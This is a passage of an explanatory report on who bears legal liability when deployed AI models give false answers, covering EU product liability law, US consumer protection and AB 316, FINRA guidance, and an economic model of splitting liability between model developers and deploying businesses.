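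The developer also has a defence. A component maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions. A prompt that tells the model always to give a confident answer, or an index that contains an outdated leaflet, would support this defence. The defence would be hard to prove if the prompt told the model to decline and the passages were correct, which gives the pharmacy another reason to keep its logs.

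In principle, the parent must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive eases this in several ways:

- Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the defendant fails to do so.
- The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the parent only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

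A parent who relies on this last rule doesn't have to explain how the model works. The companies can try to rebut each presumption. They can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but this defence is weak for fabrication because developers and independent testers have measured it for years. A company also can't blame a later software update if it controlled the update. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, so the developer will usually have that control.

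### Differences between countries

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law, while twelve others had draft laws. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria, Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Until Austria passes its law, an injured customer there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

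The national laws will differ in places. Finland won't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording for the difficulty of proof, and Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this. In the UK, which is outside the directive, strict liability is probably relevant only when AI is part of a physical product, according to Slaughter and May's summary of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement.

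### Consumer protection in the United States

The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act, so the requirements come mostly from older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to a purchase or similar decision, and the FTC doesn't have to show that the business meant to deceive. Di Giacomo's *Is Your Business Liable for What Your AI Chatbot Tells Customers?* lists ordinary chatbot replies that could cause trouble if false, including "Your order is fully refundable."

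The FTC's best-known order on AI claims concerned a company's advertising rather than any single false answer. DoNotPay had advertised its service as a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the output matched the work of a human lawyer. The order, which became final in 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. For a retailer, the closest equivalent would be a banner promising "instant, accurate answers" above an assistant that it had never tested.

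Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but they often can under state consumer protection laws. They may also have a claim under warranty law. If the assistant tells a customer before the sale that a varnish resists red wine, and this helps persuade the customer to buy it, the statement may become an express warranty. The retailer would then owe compensation if red wine stained the varnish, even if the retailer had configured the assistant carefully. Di Giacomo warns that a general disclaimer doesn't excuse a chatbot's repeated false statements when they matter to customers.

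### Blaming the software

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars civil defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system autonomously caused the harm. The rule applies both to a model's developer and to a retailer that deploys the model.

It doesn't make either of them automatically liable. The retailer can still argue that the answer didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. It can't defend itself by saying that the assistant decided on its own, but it may have a defence if the developer changed the model without notice and the retailer's tests had shown no such error. Under a related rule that Utah enacted in 2024, a business can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by showing that generative AI made the statement.

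Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 might offer some protection, but its reach is uncertain. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why a forum usually isn't liable for its users' posts. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) presents arguments for and against applying this protection to generated text. A model learns from material that other people wrote, which favours protection. But the model creates the false statement itself, which suggests that its developer is at least partly the author.

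The retailer has further reasons not to plan on this defence. It could describe the model's developer as the "someone else", but the retailer wrote the prompt and supplied the documents. It would also be asking a court to treat a statement about its own refund policy as another company's information.

### A regulated sector

FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, applies its existing rules on supervision and communications whether a person or a model writes the message. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that a model may misstate rules, policies or client information in ways that affect decisions. Its suggested practices include testing for accuracy before use, storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used and when, and having people review outputs regularly.

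The furniture retailer needs much the same controls, but a broker that neglects them risks discipline for poor supervision even if no customer has lost money. The retailer isn't subject to FINRA, though the list is a useful guide to what a court might one day expect of a careful business.

### Putting the loss on whoever can prevent it

Economists and legal scholars often favour placing a loss on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, an idea associated with Guido Calabresi's work from 1970. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm. Fabricated output complicates the rule because the provider and the deployer can both take precautions, and each sees only part of the problem.

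De Chiara and colleagues built a mathematical model of this situation. A business, the operator, has to decide whether to do something risky on an AI system's advice, such as approve a building design. The system is reliable with probability *p*, and when it is unreliable its advice is no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay to check the advice, and a check exposes unreliable advice with probability *m*. If conditions are bad with probability *q*, and going ahead then causes harm, the chance of harm is

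without a check: *q*(1 − *p*)/2

with a check: *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)/2

In the paper's numerical example, *q* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.8. For a system that is reliable 80% of the time, the chance of harm is 3% without a check and 0.6% with one.

When the operator has to pay for the harm, it makes the right decision about checking. With the example's values, it refuses to use a system that is reliable less than about 14% of the time, checks the system's advice between 14% and 89%, and trusts it above that. The developer, however, spends nothing on accuracy, because it doesn't bear the harm and buyers won't pay more for an improvement they can't observe.

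When the developer has to pay, it does invest, up to the point where further accuracy costs more than the liability it saves. But now the operator stops checking, because most of the loss falls on someone else. The paper's formulas give these results for the combined gain of both companies after paying for harm, on a scale where going ahead safely is worth 4:

| Reliability before the developer invests | Gain if the operator is liable | Gain if the developer is liable | Reliability after the developer invests |
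|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 80% | 2.04 | 2.19 | 89% |

The operator should be liable for the weaker system, because its checks are worth more than the developer's investment. The developer should be liable for the better system, where its investment is worth more than the operator's checks. The two rules are about equally good when the system starts out reliable 65% of the time. The best rule can therefore change as models improve, even if the two companies' roles stay the same.

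### Applying the argument to the controls

It is sometimes obvious who can prevent an error at the lowest cost. For example, only the retailer can delete an outdated returns page or use fixed answers to questions about refunds, and both cost it little.

Guessing is different because one developer's work can benefit many businesses. Preventing the 440 wrong answers a month that separate the most and least cautious models would be worth about $15,000 a month to this retailer. No furniture shop could train such a model for that money. But if 1,000 similar businesses used it, the benefit would be about $15 million a month, and the developer would have to do the work only once.

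Preventing errors often requires both the retailer and the model's developer to act. In the retailer's test, clear instructions prevented 71 of the 100 answers to knowledge-gap questions at almost no cost. A model less prone to guessing might have avoided most of the other 29. The retailer can prevent the first 71 errors more cheaply than the developer can, but the developer may be able to prevent the rest more cheaply. A rule that makes one company pay for all 100 would give the other too little reason to act.

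De Chiara and colleagues consider two compromises. The developer and operator could share the loss, which gives each a weaker incentive to prevent it than full liability would. Or the developer could pay only if the operator had checked the output. The second rule encourages checking, but some operators would check only to shift the liability, even when the check isn't worthwhile. Courts would also need proof that a real check took place. A log of grounding scores could provide it, but an employee's click on "approve" would be weak evidence.

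### Objections

A retailer that deploys a hosted model doesn't know how the developer trained it, which messages the developer inserts, or how the next version will behave, so it can't take precautions against the risks these create. This is a good reason to hold developers liable, but another remedy is to give deployers more information. De Chiara and colleagues find that if buyers could observe a system's accuracy, making the operator liable would lead to the right investment as well as the right checks, because developers could charge more for better systems. Independent guess rates provide some of this information, but they don't show how a model handles a retailer's own documents. The AI Act's documentation list doesn't include error rates on private documents, and a duty to publish them might achieve some of what developer liability would.

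Making developers liable could also discourage operators from checking output or raise prices for everyone. In the paper's example, the operator stops checking entirely. A real shop might not, because false promises also drive away customers and take up staff time. A business that honours its assistant's false promises already bears the loss, so making it legally liable adds little to its incentive to prevent them. The developer still lacks an incentive in that case.

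The model includes only one developer, so it doesn't show whether competition would reward accuracy without any liability. It also assumes that both companies can afford to pay damages. In practice, a small pharmacy might go bankrupt after a serious injury, and the patient would get little if only the pharmacy were liable. Joint liability under the EU directive protects the patient in that case, since the developer can be made to pay in full. But a liability cap in the contract may shift most of the loss back to the pharmacy, even if the developer could have prevented the injury at lower cost.
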